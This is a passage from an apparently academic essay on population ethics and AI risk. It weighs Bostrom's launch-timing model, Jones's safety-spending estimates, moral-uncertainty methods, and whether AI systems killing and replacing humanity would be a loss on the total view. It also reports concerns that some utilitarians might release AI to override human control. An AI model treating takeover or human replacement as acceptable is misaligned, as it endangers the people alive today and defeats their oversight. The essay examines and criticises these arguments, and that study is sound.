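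A more detailed model separates the time before such a system exists from the time between its completion and its deployment. Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest just after completion, when researchers can study the actual system. For many parameter settings, the best strategy is then to develop the technology quickly and pause for months or a few years before deploying it. If people could expect effective anti-ageing treatments without superintelligence, they could accept a longer wait.

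These results come from counting only existing people, but they don't require selfishness, because a presentist can care equally about all 10 billion of them. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, a 2021 forum post, similarly found that risks of a few percent could be rational for humanity as a whole, and that actors who cared only about their own survival should accept even higher risks.

### Objections to the model

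The model counts average years of life, regardless of who gets them. In a footnote, Bostrom allows the probability of doom to stand for the expected fraction of people who die at launch. Suppose a launch is certain to kill 97% of humanity and give the remaining 3% 1,400 years each. Life expectancy would rise from 40 to 42 years, yet almost everyone would find the launch monstrous. In one respect it is even better than Bostrom's gamble, because the survivors could have descendants, whereas losing the gamble would leave nobody alive.

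One reply is that killing people chosen by lottery is wrong in a way that allowing a risky technology isn't, even if the averages are the same. A more modest reply is that an increase in life expectancy doesn't make a risk acceptable. The modest reply is correct, so we can conclude little from the 97% figure about what we should do until we add a view about fairness.

Bostrom discusses distribution mainly as a question about timing. Old, sick and poor people have less to lose and less time to wait, so giving extra weight to the worst off generally favours an earlier launch. He considers the opposing idea that a human life is complete after about 70 years, which would favour waiting to protect the young. He rejects it because old age now brings illness and loneliness, and a successful launch could remove both.

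Haggstrom raises a different objection in *Full speed ahead!*, based on what people want. He argues that most people would refuse outright a 1,000-year lifespan that came with a substantial chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030. He considers it unacceptable paternalism to override their preferences because a calculation shows that they would gain. He thinks a launch should at least have the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and he criticizes Bostrom for not mentioning consent.

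Bostrom's paper considers people's concern for one another. A grandmother may prefer a later launch for the sake of her grandchildren, while a young person may prefer an earlier one for the sake of ageing parents. Bostrom expects these effects to roughly cancel out. Haggstrom objects that this covers only concern for people alive today. Bostrom acknowledges in a footnote that people may also have preferences about future generations, but his models leave those preferences out.

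Even a modest preference of this kind could justify a much longer wait. In the example with a 50% risk, if people would give up 10% of their best attainable life expectancy to make humanity more likely to continue, they could wait nearly 22 years instead of nine, and the risk at launch would fall from 32% to 16%. A presentist can count this preference as part of existing people's welfare, if getting what you want for the world is part of your life going well. The view would still count only existing people, but what comes after them would affect their welfare.

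Without such preferences, presentism is completely indifferent. If the 10 billion people alive today all had a welfare of 10 and then died childless, it would rank that future equal with vast flourishing. Many people will think this is reason enough to reject the view. Someone who gives it only partial weight can still use Bostrom's results, since they show a real loss from delay that arguments about future generations tend to leave out.

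Bostrom says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, and he leaves the perspective of future generations for later work. Haggstrom considers this a deniability clause and holds Bostrom responsible for choosing to publish this half of the analysis first. That objection concerns Bostrom's priorities and doesn't affect whether his conclusions follow from his premises.

### Spending on safety without counting future people

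In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) also ignores future generations but reaches a conclusion that sounds much more cautious. He starts from the value that US agencies place on a life, roughly $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual GDP per capita. For comparison, he estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

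In his model, people divide their income between consumption and reducing a one-time risk of extinction. The baseline risk is 1%, realized after ten years. Spending can eliminate at most half of this risk, and spending an amount equal to one year's GDP would eliminate a quarter of it. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67%.

Jones varied these assumptions in 10 million simulations, with the initial risk ranging from 0% to 2%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65.1% of the simulations. In 33.1%, the best policy was to spend nothing, because the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it. The case for large spending therefore depends heavily on whether spending reduces the risk, and Jones assumed the ranges for that effect rather than measuring them.

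Jones and Bostrom disagree less than it seems, because they consider different ways of reducing risk. Jones models safety work that costs money but doesn't delay AI, while Bostrom models safety work that delays AI, so people die waiting for it. With 1,400 years at stake, lowering the risk at launch by one percentage point adds 14 years to the life expectancy of everyone alive, more than a third of what they have without superintelligence. A presentist who accepted Bostrom's case for an early launch would therefore have a strong reason to pay for any safety work that doesn't delay it.

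Jones had previously studied whether to develop AI at all if it raises economic growth to 10% a year but might kill everyone. In slides summarizing the results, Jones (2025) reports that people whose benefit from consumption rises with its logarithm would accept a 33% risk of extinction. If the benefit levels off faster, as it does in standard models with more risk aversion, the acceptable risk falls to 2% or less, because people who are already rich gain little from more consumption. If AI also halves death rates, even these more cautious people would accept a risk of about 25%, because extra years of life are worth much more to them than extra consumption.

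## Replacement of humanity by digital minds

The total view ranks digital replacement second of the five futures, although AI systems kill every human in it. Some people in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good, accept this kind of ranking. They argue that, if everyone's welfare counts equally, nobody has shown that a takeover by unaligned AI (AI that doesn't share human preferences) would make the long-run future worse.

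### Why an AI civilization might be worth as much

An asteroid that killed everyone would also end civilization on Earth, but AI systems that killed everyone would probably build a civilization of their own. The argument from scale holds that preventing extinction matters enormously because so many lives would follow. It therefore applies to extinction caused by AI only if a machine civilization would be worth much less than a human one.

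On the total view, a future in which digital minds replace humanity isn't worth less merely because those minds want different things. Some people get satisfaction from owning a luxury watch, and an AI system might get as much from making a paperclip. Aligning AI with human preferences therefore adds value only if it leads to more conscious beings or to better lives. Defenders of this argument doubt that alignment does either.

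There are two reasons to think digital minds could be conscious whether or not they share human preferences. First, octopuses and humans are probably both conscious, but their last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 500 million years ago. Consciousness therefore seems to have evolved at least twice, and may be a common product of complex minds. Second, many theories explain consciousness by how a mind processes information rather than what it is made of, and software can process information whatever its preferences.

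Defenders argue that AI systems' goals will probably build on human ideas of what is valuable, rather than being random, because developers train the systems on human writing. But human preferences are a poor guide to total welfare. Few people are total utilitarians, many prefer a small, rich population to a large, poorer one, and people usually create other conscious creatures to use them, for example as food. Most people would rather leave a wilderness alone than build data centres on it, even if happy minds filled the data centres. An AI civilization without these preferences might produce more welfare than one that respected them.

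If all this is right, alignment could be roughly neutral on the total view, or even harmful. Defenders of this argument don't conclude that a takeover would be fine. One that killed everyone would be a disaster on any view centred on people alive now, and also for anyone who values the human species for its own sake, which none of the four population axiologies does. Those two outlooks differ mainly over delay. Someone who values the species could accept a hundred-year delay in curing ageing, and billions of early deaths, to cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point, but someone who counts only people alive now could not.

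### Why human control might still be worth more

Critics reply that an AI civilization could waste most of its resources even if its members were conscious. A mind designed to have a wonderful life could be worth far more than one that happens to be conscious while it builds computer chips. The comparison then depends on who would deliberately create good lives. If each life takes the same resources, humans could match the value of digital replacement by using a fifth as much on lives with a welfare of 10 as the AI systems use on theirs, even if humans wasted the rest.

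A toy model shows why humans might be more likely to do this. Suppose a mind with human moral concepts could hold any of a million values, and humanity holds a thousand of them, each with equal influence. Total utilitarianism is one of the thousand, so it guides a thousandth of the resources if humans stay in control. If an AI system holds a random selection of the million, total utilitarianism guides only a millionth on average. The size of the selection doesn't change this average, because a larger selection is more likely to include total utilitarianism but gives it a smaller share.

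The factor of a thousand is an assumption, and the defenders reject the premise that the AI's values would be a random draw. They say creating good experiences is a simple aim that many kinds of conscious beings might arrive at. They add that utilitarianism hardly existed as a cultural force 500 years ago, so someone who fears losing it to AI should also fear losing it to our grandchildren. Critics answer that our grandchildren will have much more in common with us than AI will. People become utilitarians partly because they feel pleasure and pain and empathize with others who do. Today's training methods use reward to adjust an AI system from outside, never as an input to its thinking, so it isn't clear that anything in the system works like pain.

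Another reply is that people who live for millions of years and become much more intelligent may come to want very different things, so present-day meat-eating and family size are weak evidence of what humanity would eventually do with galaxies. One critic guesses that, compared with what he would want after ideal reflection, control by other humans would reduce the value of the future by a factor of 5 to 20, and control by unaligned AI by a factor of 20 to 100. Even a 100-fold reduction leaves the AI civilization with 1% of the ideal. If the ideal is vast flourishing, that is about 800,000 times what the small civilization keeps. So someone can reject the case for indifference and still have to rank many AI takeovers above a small human utopia.

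Humans who stay in control could also create digital successors later if they decided that would be better, whereas extinct humans can't return. Defenders of the argument object that this option is valuable only if humans would choose well, and whether they would is the point in dispute.

On the total view, an AI takeover isn't automatically a near-total loss, but uncertainty about what AI systems would want doesn't make a takeover and human control equally good. Suppose a takeover has a 50% chance of leading to digital replacement and otherwise leads to nothing of value, so that it keeps 10% of the value at stake in expectation. If human control has a 20% chance of leading to vast flourishing and otherwise leads to the small civilization, it keeps 20%, so preventing the takeover would still save a tenth of the value at stake in expectation.

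### Three questions about replacement

Replacement scenarios can differ in at least three ways: whether the successors are conscious, how good their lives are, and whether the people alive today are killed or die naturally. The table varies one of these at a time and keeps extinction and the best future on each view unchanged.

| Version of digital replacement | Total | Average | Critical-level, α = 3 | Person-affecting |
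|---|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 80% | 91% | 114% | 100% |
| The successors are not conscious | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| The successors have a welfare of 10 instead of 2 | about 0% | 18% | about 0% | 100% |
| Existing people live out their lives at a welfare of 10 | 80% | 91% | 114% | 0% |

On the total view, the loss depends almost entirely on whether the successors are conscious and how good their lives are, and hardly at all on what happens to the people alive today. On person-affecting views, only the fate of the people alive today affects the loss, as long as the successors don't suffer. On the average view, the quality of the successors' lives matters most, and whether they are conscious changes the loss by only nine percentage points. If the successors have a welfare of 10, the loss is still 18%, because the best future on the average view is the small civilization, where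 average welfare is 11.98.

On a critical-level view with the level set at 3, the digital minds make the world worse if they are conscious, because their lives are only modestly good and fall below that level. Someone who holds this view and expects lives like these should therefore hope that the digital minds are not conscious.

Disputes about whether AI successors would be "worthy" often confuse these questions. Two people can agree that the successors would be conscious and happy but still disagree about the replacement, because one is thinking about the 10^20 new lives and the other about the 10 billion deaths.

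### How likely consciousness has to be

Nobody knows whether digital minds would be conscious, so suppose they are with probability p. If they aren't, no successor of moral value exists and the outcome is as bad as extinction. On the total view, digital replacement then keeps an expected share of

$$p \times 20\% + (1 - p) \times 0\% = 20\% \times p$$

The small civilization keeps about 1.2 parts in 100 million. Digital replacement therefore ranks higher unless p is below about 6 in 100 million. It ranks below disempowerment without death only if p is below about 1 in 370 million. Few people who doubt that machines can be conscious are that confident.

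The size of the loss is much more sensitive to p than the ranking is. The loss is 90% if p is one half and 98% if p is one in ten. Doubts about consciousness can therefore remove most of the value that digital replacement keeps without changing its place in the ranking.

The threshold depends on ranking gambles by their expected total welfare. Greaves defines existential catastrophe by a loss of expected value, but notes that people who prefer another decision theory can substitute their own notion of value under uncertainty, and that the details don't affect her discussion. They do greatly affect the threshold here. Under the bounded formula used earlier for the total view, with the constant at 10^13, the small civilization keeps 70% of the value and digital replacement keeps nearly 100% if the minds are conscious. Digital replacement then ranks higher only if p is above 70%. This threshold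 is about ten million times higher than the previous one because the bounded formula gives much less weight to a small chance of an enormous population.

The calculation also assumes that the minds have a welfare of 2 if they are conscious. If they were equally likely to have a welfare of 2 or −2, their expected contribution would be zero for every p, and the small civilization would clearly rank higher. A high probability of consciousness increases both the expected gain if their welfare is positive and the expected loss if it is negative.

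Doubts about machine consciousness might also apply to vast flourishing. If its later inhabitants were software too, and were conscious if and only if the AI successors would be, its expected value would also be proportional to p. Digital replacement would keep 20% of that value unless p was tiny, so the loss would stay at 80%. Someone who expects humanity's descendants to live on computers therefore can't apply these doubts only to AI successors.

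### When extinction doesn't count as extinction

Under many definitions, humanity can go extinct and still have successors. Greaves argues that, from an impartial standpoint, what makes humanity special is its intelligence and high degree of sentience, so a takeover by other beings with both properties, including artificial ones, need not be a catastrophe. She adds in a footnote that even a takeover by AI without sentience need not be one if that AI went on to create large numbers of other beings with high welfare.

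Moorhouse and MacAskill set a similar condition for the zero point of their scale, which requires that no morally valuable successor replace humanity. *Better Futures* says in a footnote that AI systems could run a near-best society if they converged on the right moral view and were motivated to act on it. *Discussion Thread* also defined the terms of a debate on the Effective Altruism Forum to cover more than humans, on the grounds that most expected value probably lies in worlds with flourishing digital minds.

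The philosophy paper *'Humanity'* points out that humanity would continue even if different people replaced everyone now alive, as happens over about a century. This is a reason not to tie humanity to particular individuals. People who defend indifference to replacement by AI treat it as another change of generation. But the comparison applies only to what comes after the replacement, since ordinary generations don't kill their predecessors.

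Forethought's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* defines failing to survive as becoming locked into a future with almost no value, which can give odd results. On the total view, digital replacement keeps 20% of the value, so it would count as survival even though every human is killed. Disempowerment without death would count as a failure to survive. A presentist using the same definition would reverse both classifications.

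Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, warns that such definitions can hide a deep disagreement. Two people may both say we should avoid human extinction, while one means the end of *Homo sapiens* and the other would be content with a new species in its place. Torres notes that Bostrom's phrase "Earth-originating intelligent life" would cover a superintelligence that killed us all. Unlike Greaves's version, the phrase would also cover an unconscious superintelligence, since it doesn't mention sentience.

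### What would be bad about extinction by superintelligence

Torres sorts views about extinction by distinguishing Going Extinct, the process by which people die out, from Being Extinct, the state that follows. Nearly everyone agrees that the process would be bad if it involved suffering or early death, but views differ on the resulting state.

Views about extinction differ on how bad a catastrophe becomes as it kills a growing share of humanity. On an "equivalence" view, extinction is bad only because of how people go extinct, so the badness rises with the number of deaths and stops rising when the last person dies. On a "further-loss" view, the badness jumps when the last person dies, because all the value of the future is lost too. On a "pro-extinctionist" view, the situation improves once nobody is left, although most people who hold this view still condemn killing anyone to bring that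 about.

In one of Torres's scenarios, a superintelligence persuades everyone, with good arguments and no coercion, that having children is wrong, and humanity dies out over 120 years. On an equivalence view, nothing bad has happened, while further-loss theorists would call it a colossal loss. The nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick said that a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes".

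Presentism is an equivalence view in this sense, and the total view is normally a further-loss view. Torres notes, however, that some further-loss views become pro-extinctionist if "humanity" means only our own species. The total view is a clear example, because it favours a future without us if happy digital successors would use the universe better than humans could.

Torres also lists further losses that don't concern welfare: art, science, unfinished projects such as a complete theory of the universe, and the memory of people who have died. Digital successors might preserve some of these, since software trained on human writing could keep reading it. Whether they would do so is a separate question from whether they were happy, and none of the four population axiologies covers it.

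Torres, who holds a qualified equivalence view, stresses that this view doesn't make violent extinction a minor matter. We find it hard to feel the difference between a million deaths and eight billion. The last generation might also suffer in a way that victims of other disasters don't, because they would know that everything was ending.

### The charge against utilitarians at AI companies

*Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, 2026) argues that if AI systems can feel more pleasure than humans from the same resources, total utilitarianism recommends giving them all the resources. Philosophers have long used an imaginary being like this, called a "utility monster", as an objection to utilitarianism, and sentient AI could make it real. The essay concludes that utilitarian influence at AI companies is an insider threat.

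The essay's evidence that such views are common comes partly from estimates by Andrew Critch, a researcher at UC Berkeley. He estimates that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because AI would be morally superior, and that roughly another 5% accept it because AI would be fitter for survival. The essay gives no method for these estimates. It also lists ties between staff at AI companies and effective altruism, but such ties don't show what anyone would do, and the essay concedes that perhaps none of the people it names would endorse extinction.

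The essay makes a more careful claim about trade-offs, using a compromise from a paper by Carl Shulman and Bostrom in which digital minds receive 99.99% of resources and humans 0.01%. On the total view, reserving this share for humans loses at most about 0.01% of the value. If the people alive today received 0.01% of the welfare in vast flourishing, each would have 10 million units, which could be more than enough. So as long as sharing is possible, killing anyone would gain little on the total view.

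The conflict appears when nobody can guarantee the compromise. Suppose voters decide to keep humans in control of everything, even though civilization would be much smaller as a result. AI Frontiers raises the concern that some utilitarians would release AI systems to overturn that decision, even at some risk of extinction. The figures for the five futures support the reasoning behind such a choice, but they don't show that people would make it. On the total view, one should give up a guaranteed small flourishing civilization for a gamble with a 1 in 16 million chance of digital replacement and extinction otherwise.

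Readers in the forum thread *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*, which attributes the essay to Dan Hendrycks, object that utilitarians can favour human survival if they doubt that AI systems will be conscious or happy. Readers also argue that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue its own goals, which needn't include anyone's wellbeing, so even someone who wanted happy AI successors would have to solve alignment first. One reader complains that the essay rejects impartiality because people dislike its conclusions, when slave owners would have disliked them too.

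That last objection is partly fair, but an unwelcome conclusion can still be evidence against a principle, particularly when the conclusion is that killing everyone could be an improvement. The essay's alternative, Eigenism, also has problems. It weights each person's concern for others by how closely connected they are. According to a commenter, the theory's paper gives the family dog about 75% of the moral weight of all strangers from different cultures combined. Under Eigenism, the loss scale would also depend on who is using it, so the same replacement could be a near-total loss for a human and no loss for a digital mind.

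### Can a share of value register a wrong?

Much of the resistance to replacement comes from the thought that killing people wrongs them, whatever happens afterwards. Critics of the case for indifference compare it to accepting genocide whenever the new population would be happier or more numerous. Contractualism, one of the theories Torres discusses, explains the wrong without referring to later lives. On this theory, roughly, an act is wrong if it violates a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. A person about to be killed can reasonably reject any principle that permits the killing, however many digital minds would follow.

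One way to fit this into the measure is to count wrongful killing as bad in itself, in addition to the welfare it destroys. Greaves allows for something like this when she notes that a large enough loss of value other than welfare could count as an existential catastrophe. On the total view, each of the 10 billion killings would have to count as a loss of about 20 billion units, the value of two billion excellent lives, for digital replacement to rank as low as the small civilization.

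If one in two billion of the later people in vast flourishing were murdered, penalties that large would add up to 10^21 units and cancel the entire value of that future. Murder is far more common than that today, with about 440,000 cases a year according to the figure Torres cites. A smaller penalty avoids this result but leaves digital replacement ranked far above the small civilization.

AI systems kill everyone in the extinction future, which sets the zero point, as well as in digital replacement. A penalty that applies to both futures leaves the gap between them unchanged. With a penalty of 20 billion units per victim, the gap between extinction and vast flourishing grows by a fifth, so the loss from digital replacement rises only from 80% to 83%. The small civilization's loss falls from almost 100% to 83% because nobody is murdered in it. The wrong would count fully against digital replacement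 only if the zero point were an extinction in which nobody was wronged, such as the voluntary one that Torres describes.

Alternatively, the wrong of replacing humanity can be treated as a limit on what people may do instead of being counted as lost value. MacAskill leaves room for this by saying that his essays don't require anyone to maximize the good by whatever means, and by setting aside whether a great future must come about through a just process. Someone can then accept that digital replacement loses only 80% of the value and still believe that nobody may bring it about.

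The objection fits more naturally here, since it concerns what the killers do to their victims and not how the universe turns out. But a rule against killing applies most directly to the killers, here the AI systems. It applies to their developers only if it also covers exposing people to a risk of death without their consent. And it doesn't settle how much everyone else should sacrifice to prevent the killing. They need a further reason to act, such as the special obligations to people alive today that MacAskill mentions.

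## Expected loss across risks, and uncertainty between views

Decisions about AI make some of the five futures more likely and others less likely, so we need to compare risks as well as outcomes. Risk X is a 40% chance of extinction and a 60% chance of vast flourishing. Risk Y is a 50% chance of disempowerment without death and a 50% chance of vast flourishing. To get a risk's expected share lost, we multiply each outcome's loss by its probability and add the results.

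| View | Risk X | Risk Y | Smaller loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 0.4 × 100% + 0.6 × 0% = 40% | 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 0% = 50% | X |
| Critical-level, α = 3 | 0.4 × 100% + 0.6 × 0% = 40% | 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 0% = 50% | X |
| Average | 0.4 × 100% + 0.6 × 18% = 51% | 0.5 × 64% + 0.5 × 18% = 41% | Y |
| Existing people only | 0.4 × 100% + 0.6 × 0% = 40% | 0.5 × 56% + 0.5 × 0% = 28% | Y |

Y is less likely than X to lead to vast flourishing, but if things go wrong, people live on under AI control instead of dying. Let k be the gain from disempowerment over extinction, as a fraction of the gain from vast flourishing over extinction. In expectation, X keeps 0.6 of the gain from vast flourishing and Y keeps 0.5 + 0.5k, so Y is better whenever k is above 0.2. On the total and critical-level views, k is a few parts in 10 billion, so X is better. On the other two views, Y is better because k is 4/9: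 disempowerment raises welfare from 1 to 5, and vast flourishing raises it from 1 to 10. The average view's losses are higher only because the small civilization sets its ceiling, which affects both risks and doesn't change their order.

The average view's preference for Y also depends on taking the expected average. Under the alternative rule, which divides expected total welfare by the expected number of people, both risks score almost exactly 10, with X ahead by about five billionths of a unit.

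### When the ceiling is uncertain

The expected share lost can differ from the share of expected value lost if we don't know how good the best attainable future is. Suppose there is an even chance that settling other stars is feasible. The best attainable future is worth 100 units more than extinction if settlement is feasible, and 10 units more if it isn't. Plan A keeps everyone in the solar system and yields 10 units either way. Plan B commits everything to leaving, and yields 60 units if settlement is feasible and nothing otherwise.

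| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Share lost if the ceiling is 10 | 0% | 100% |
| Share lost if the ceiling is 100 | 90% | 40% |
| Expected share lost | 45% | 70% |
| Expected value | 10 | 30 |
| Share of expected value lost | 82% | 45% |

The last row compares each plan's expected value with the expected ceiling of 55. The two measures rank the plans in opposite orders because a unit of value adds a tenth to the share when the ceiling is 10, but only a hundredth when it is 100. The last row is therefore the right measure for maximising expected value.

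Moorhouse and MacAskill avoid this problem because their scale has a single best feasible future. If that future is worth 100 units, Plan A loses 90% and Plan B loses 70% in expectation, in line with their expected values. The comparison of X and Y also avoids it, because each view has one fixed ceiling for the five futures.

### Judging a risk by what happens and by what was likely

If people run risk Y and end up in vast flourishing, they have lost nothing, although on the total view the expected loss was 50%. Greaves contrasts her expected-value definition of existential catastrophe with one based on actual losses, which counts an event as a catastrophe if it causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future.

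Under the definition based on actual losses, a good deed can count as an existential catastrophe. Helping someone across a road, for example, changes who is born later, and this could lead to a permanent dictatorship a century on. Greaves finds this result "arguably a little strange" but not clearly wrong, since calling the deed a catastrophe doesn't imply that anyone should have spent resources on preventing it. The definition's practical drawback is that we can never be sure in advance which events are catastrophes.

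The two definitions can give different answers when a disaster might be reversed. Suppose disempowerment without death had a 1% chance of ending early and leading to vast flourishing. On the total view, the actual loss would be either nearly 100% or nothing, and the expected loss would be 99%. That 1% chance would be worth almost 20 million times as much as everything else in the disempowered future. For someone who counts only existing people, it would lower the expected loss only from 56% to 55%. If the disempowerment ended early, then on Greaves's account we could describe the whole history as an existential catastrophe followed by an "existential eucatastrophe", an event that raises expected value by a comparably large amount.

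A choice between X and Y has to rely on expected losses, which depend on the probabilities we use. Greaves considers both the probabilities that an evaluator's evidence supports and objective chances, which can differ sharply. If AI systems had already secured permanent control without anyone noticing, the objective chance of escape would be close to zero, but the evaluator's evidence would still support a higher probability.

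### Why large populations favour the total view

Someone who isn't sure which population axiology is right still has to choose between X and Y. In *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*, Greaves and Ord examine a rule that treats moral uncertainty like any other uncertainty. We multiply the value each view assigns to an option by our credence in that view (how confident we are that it is right), add up the results for each option, and choose the option with the highest total.

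In one of their examples, humanity can expect to last another million years, with 7 billion new people each century. The present generation could give up 0.1% of its lifetime welfare to reduce the risk of imminent extinction by 1 in 100,000. This sacrifice is equivalent to losing 7 million lives, and it saves an expected 700 million future lives. The net gain on the total view is therefore 99 times the loss on a person-affecting view, so the sacrifice has the higher expected value if one's credence in the total view exceeds about 1% of one's credence in the person-affecting view. If humanity could expect to last ten times as long, this threshold would fall to about 0.1%.

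The threshold keeps falling because the loss to existing people stays the same while the number of future lives grows. Greaves and Ord find the same pattern for average and variable-value views, on which the badness of the sacrifice also stays within a fixed limit. As the population grows, the total view eventually determines the choice, given any nonzero credence in it. In their example about settling 100,000 planets, a relative credence of 1 in 100 million is enough.

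Suppose we add one person whose life is good but below average. In a larger population, this person lowers the average by less, so the loss on the average view is smaller, while the gain on the total view stays the same. Someone who divides their credence between the two views should therefore follow the total view when the population is large. This reverses the idea behind variable-value views that numbers matter less as the population grows.

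Strictly speaking, the view that dominates is a critical-level view, which may not be the total view. Greaves and Ord note that credences in several critical levels act like a single credence in the weighted average of those levels. For example, 40% in the total view and 10% in a critical level of α have the same effect as 50% in a critical level of α/5. This matters for digital replacement, which is worse than extinction once the level is above 2. If someone divides their credence between the total view and a critical level of 3, the combined level is above 2 when more than two-thirds of that credence is in the critical-level view.

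Greaves and Ord haven't proved that the total view outweighs every plausible rival. To avoid being outweighed, a view has to count the larger population as worse by an amount that grows without limit, and they doubt that any serious view does. The simple form of the asymmetry, which isn't among the views they list, can do this. If one later life in 100 million has a welfare of −10, each additional group of 100 million lives makes the world worse by 10 units on the asymmetry and better by about a billion on the total view. The ratio stays at about 100 million to one however large the population gets, so the total view still outweighs the asymmetry at most credences in the total view, but not at arbitrarily low ones.

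### Ten percent credence in the total view

Suppose you have 10% credence in the total view and 90% in counting only existing people. One way to combine the views is to average the expected shares lost:

$$X: \; 0.1 \times 40\% + 0.9 \times 40\% = 40\%$$

$$Y: \; 0.1 \times 50\% + 0.9 \times 28\% \approx 30\%$$

Y is clearly better. Alternatively, you can average raw welfare, assuming that a unit of welfare for an existing person is worth the same on both views. On the total view, X is better by 10% of 10^21, or 10^20 units. If only existing people count, X gains 0.6 × 9 × 10^10 = 5.4 × 10^10 units over extinction and Y gains 6.5 × 10^10, so Y is better by 1.1 × 10^10. Weighted by credence, X's advantage is 10^19 and Y's is about 10^10, so X now comes out ahead by a factor of about a billion, although neither your credences nor the facts have changed.

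The two methods use different exchange rates between the views. Averaging the shares gives the gap between extinction and the best future the same weight on both views. That gap is 10^21 units of welfare on the total view and 9 × 10^10 if only existing people count. A unit of welfare for someone alive today therefore counts about 11 billion times as much on the second view as on the first, even though the views agree on how valuable it is to make that person better off.

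The next table shows how much credence in the total view is enough to favour X under different methods.

| Method | Credence at which X becomes better |
|---|---|
| Follow the view with the highest credence | 50% |
| Average the shares | 55% |
| Make the values of the five futures vary equally on each view | 51% |
| Use a common unit of welfare | about 1 in 9 billion |

### Choosing how much say each view gets

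Scoring every view from 0 to 1 determines how much influence each view gets when we average across them, though it is a neutral convention for one view on its own. Moorhouse and MacAskill call the choice "entirely arbitrary".

The best argument for the 0-to-1 scale is that it gives views roughly equal influence, so a view can't dominate just because it uses enormous numbers. But what counts as equal depends on which futures are on the list. Suppose we add a sixth future, in which the people alive today receive 1% of the welfare in vast flourishing, or 10^9 units each. Total welfare is the same as in vast flourishing, so the total view's shares don't change. If only existing people count, however, the ceiling rises so far that X and Y both lose almost everything and the difference between them nearly disappears. With 10% credence in the total view, the average loss is now 94% for X and 95%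 for Y. Adding the sixth future has made X the better choice, even though neither risk can lead to that future.

Moorhouse and MacAskill make a related objection using the history of astronomy. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the part of the universe we could affect is over a billion times larger than people had thought. On a linear view, the best possible future became correspondingly better. If we hold the gap between extinction and the best future fixed, this discovery would cut the linear view's influence on choices with stakes of a known size to less than a billionth of what it was. Moorhouse and MacAskill call that absurd, and it's hard to see why a larger universe should make a view less relevant to ordinary choices.

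A common unit of welfare avoids both problems. It seems natural for this pair of views, which agree about the people they both count. Greaves and Ord call this a content-based comparison, because it uses what the views have in common. The method works less well for the total and average views, which rank populations of the same size alike but share no unit of value. If a one-unit rise in the average is worth as much as giving everyone alive today one more unit, the rise equals 10^10 units of total welfare, and a tiny credence in the total view is enough to favour X. If we match the views on a population of 10^20, the rise equals 10^20 units, and X is better only when credence in the total view is above 52%.

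A common unit also gives the total view great influence, even when credence in it is low. Greaves and Ord accept that this kind of result can count against the method. A minuscule credence that setting cats on fire is extremely good shouldn't guide anyone's choices, and neither should a mugger's promise of an astronomical reward for your wallet. But they think most decisions about population are more like buying home insurance, which is sensible even if the chance of a claim is below 1%. They think an honest inquirer should have at least about 1% credence in the total or critical-level views, and that following those views overrides only mild contrary preferences.

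A 10% credence looks more like the insurance case, but choosing X over Y means accepting a 40% risk of death for everyone alive, which isn't a small sacrifice. With the same credences and a common unit, Greaves and Ord's method even ranks digital replacement above the small flourishing civilization, although you are 90% confident in a view on which replacement is the worst possible outcome. So the part of their defence that relies on the sacrifice being small doesn't extend to these futures. They say that rejecting their method because of such results would not be unreasonable, but whoever does so needs an alternative.

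One compromise is to scale the views so that each one's values have the same variance across possible futures. Moorhouse and MacAskill find this more plausible than fixing the endpoints. With the five futures weighted equally, it gives almost the same result as averaging the shares. If great futures are rare, though, most futures are close to worthless on the total view, and equalising the variance widens the gap between those futures and the best ones, which gives the total view more influence. This method therefore requires a probability distribution over futures, and people can disagree about that too.

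Moorhouse and MacAskill use an example with three utilitarian views, each with one-third credence, to show how much the method of comparing value across views matters. Value has no limit in either direction on the first view, only an upper limit on the second, and both upper and lower limits on the third. A safe option offers a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, with eutopia and extinction at 5% each. An ambitious option offers a 70% chance of eutopia, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. If extinction is set at 0 and the best future at 1, the safe option is worth about 0.53 and the ambitious one about −333, because the worst future scores −10,000 on the view with only an upper limit. Scaling the views to equal variance instead makes the options almost equal, with the safe one slightly ahead.

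The ambitious option wins if we instead compare the views in pairs. Suffering seems to be equally bad on the unlimited view and the view with only an upper limit, and the good futures seem to be equally good on the two limited views. Linking these judgments puts all three views on one scale, where the most value is at stake on the unlimited view. Moorhouse and MacAskill tentatively conclude that unlimited views should have more influence over choices between good futures. They mention an opposing argument in a footnote. Before knowing what the world is like, someone who held an unlimited view would want the most influence in worlds where far more value is possible than in ours, and so would accept very little influence here.

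### A parliament of views

*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) develops a different approach, which Bostrom first suggested in 2006. You imagine a parliament where each moral view has delegates in proportion to your credence in it. The delegates bargain and then vote, and the option with the most votes wins. But the delegates believe that each option's chance of winning will equal its share of the votes, which gives even a large majority a reason to bargain with a small minority.

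With 10 delegates for the total view and 90 for existing people, Y beats X if X and Y are the only options. But the delegates could propose a version of Y in which the AI systems, if they take control, also create 10^20 minds with a welfare of 2. People alive today would live just as well under this version, so the 90 delegates lose nothing. On the total view, the expected loss from Y falls from 50% to 40%, the same as for X. Everyone could vote for this version if people can still influence what the AI systems do after taking control.

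The parliament doesn't need a common unit of value, and a view doesn't get more delegates because it implies higher stakes. The parliament also avoids a problem with following only the view you find most likely. If your 90% credence in counting existing people were split evenly among twelve slightly different versions, each would have 7.5%. The total view, at 10%, would be the most likely, so you would follow it and choose X, although all twelve versions favoured Y. In the parliament, the delegates for those versions would still vote together for Y.

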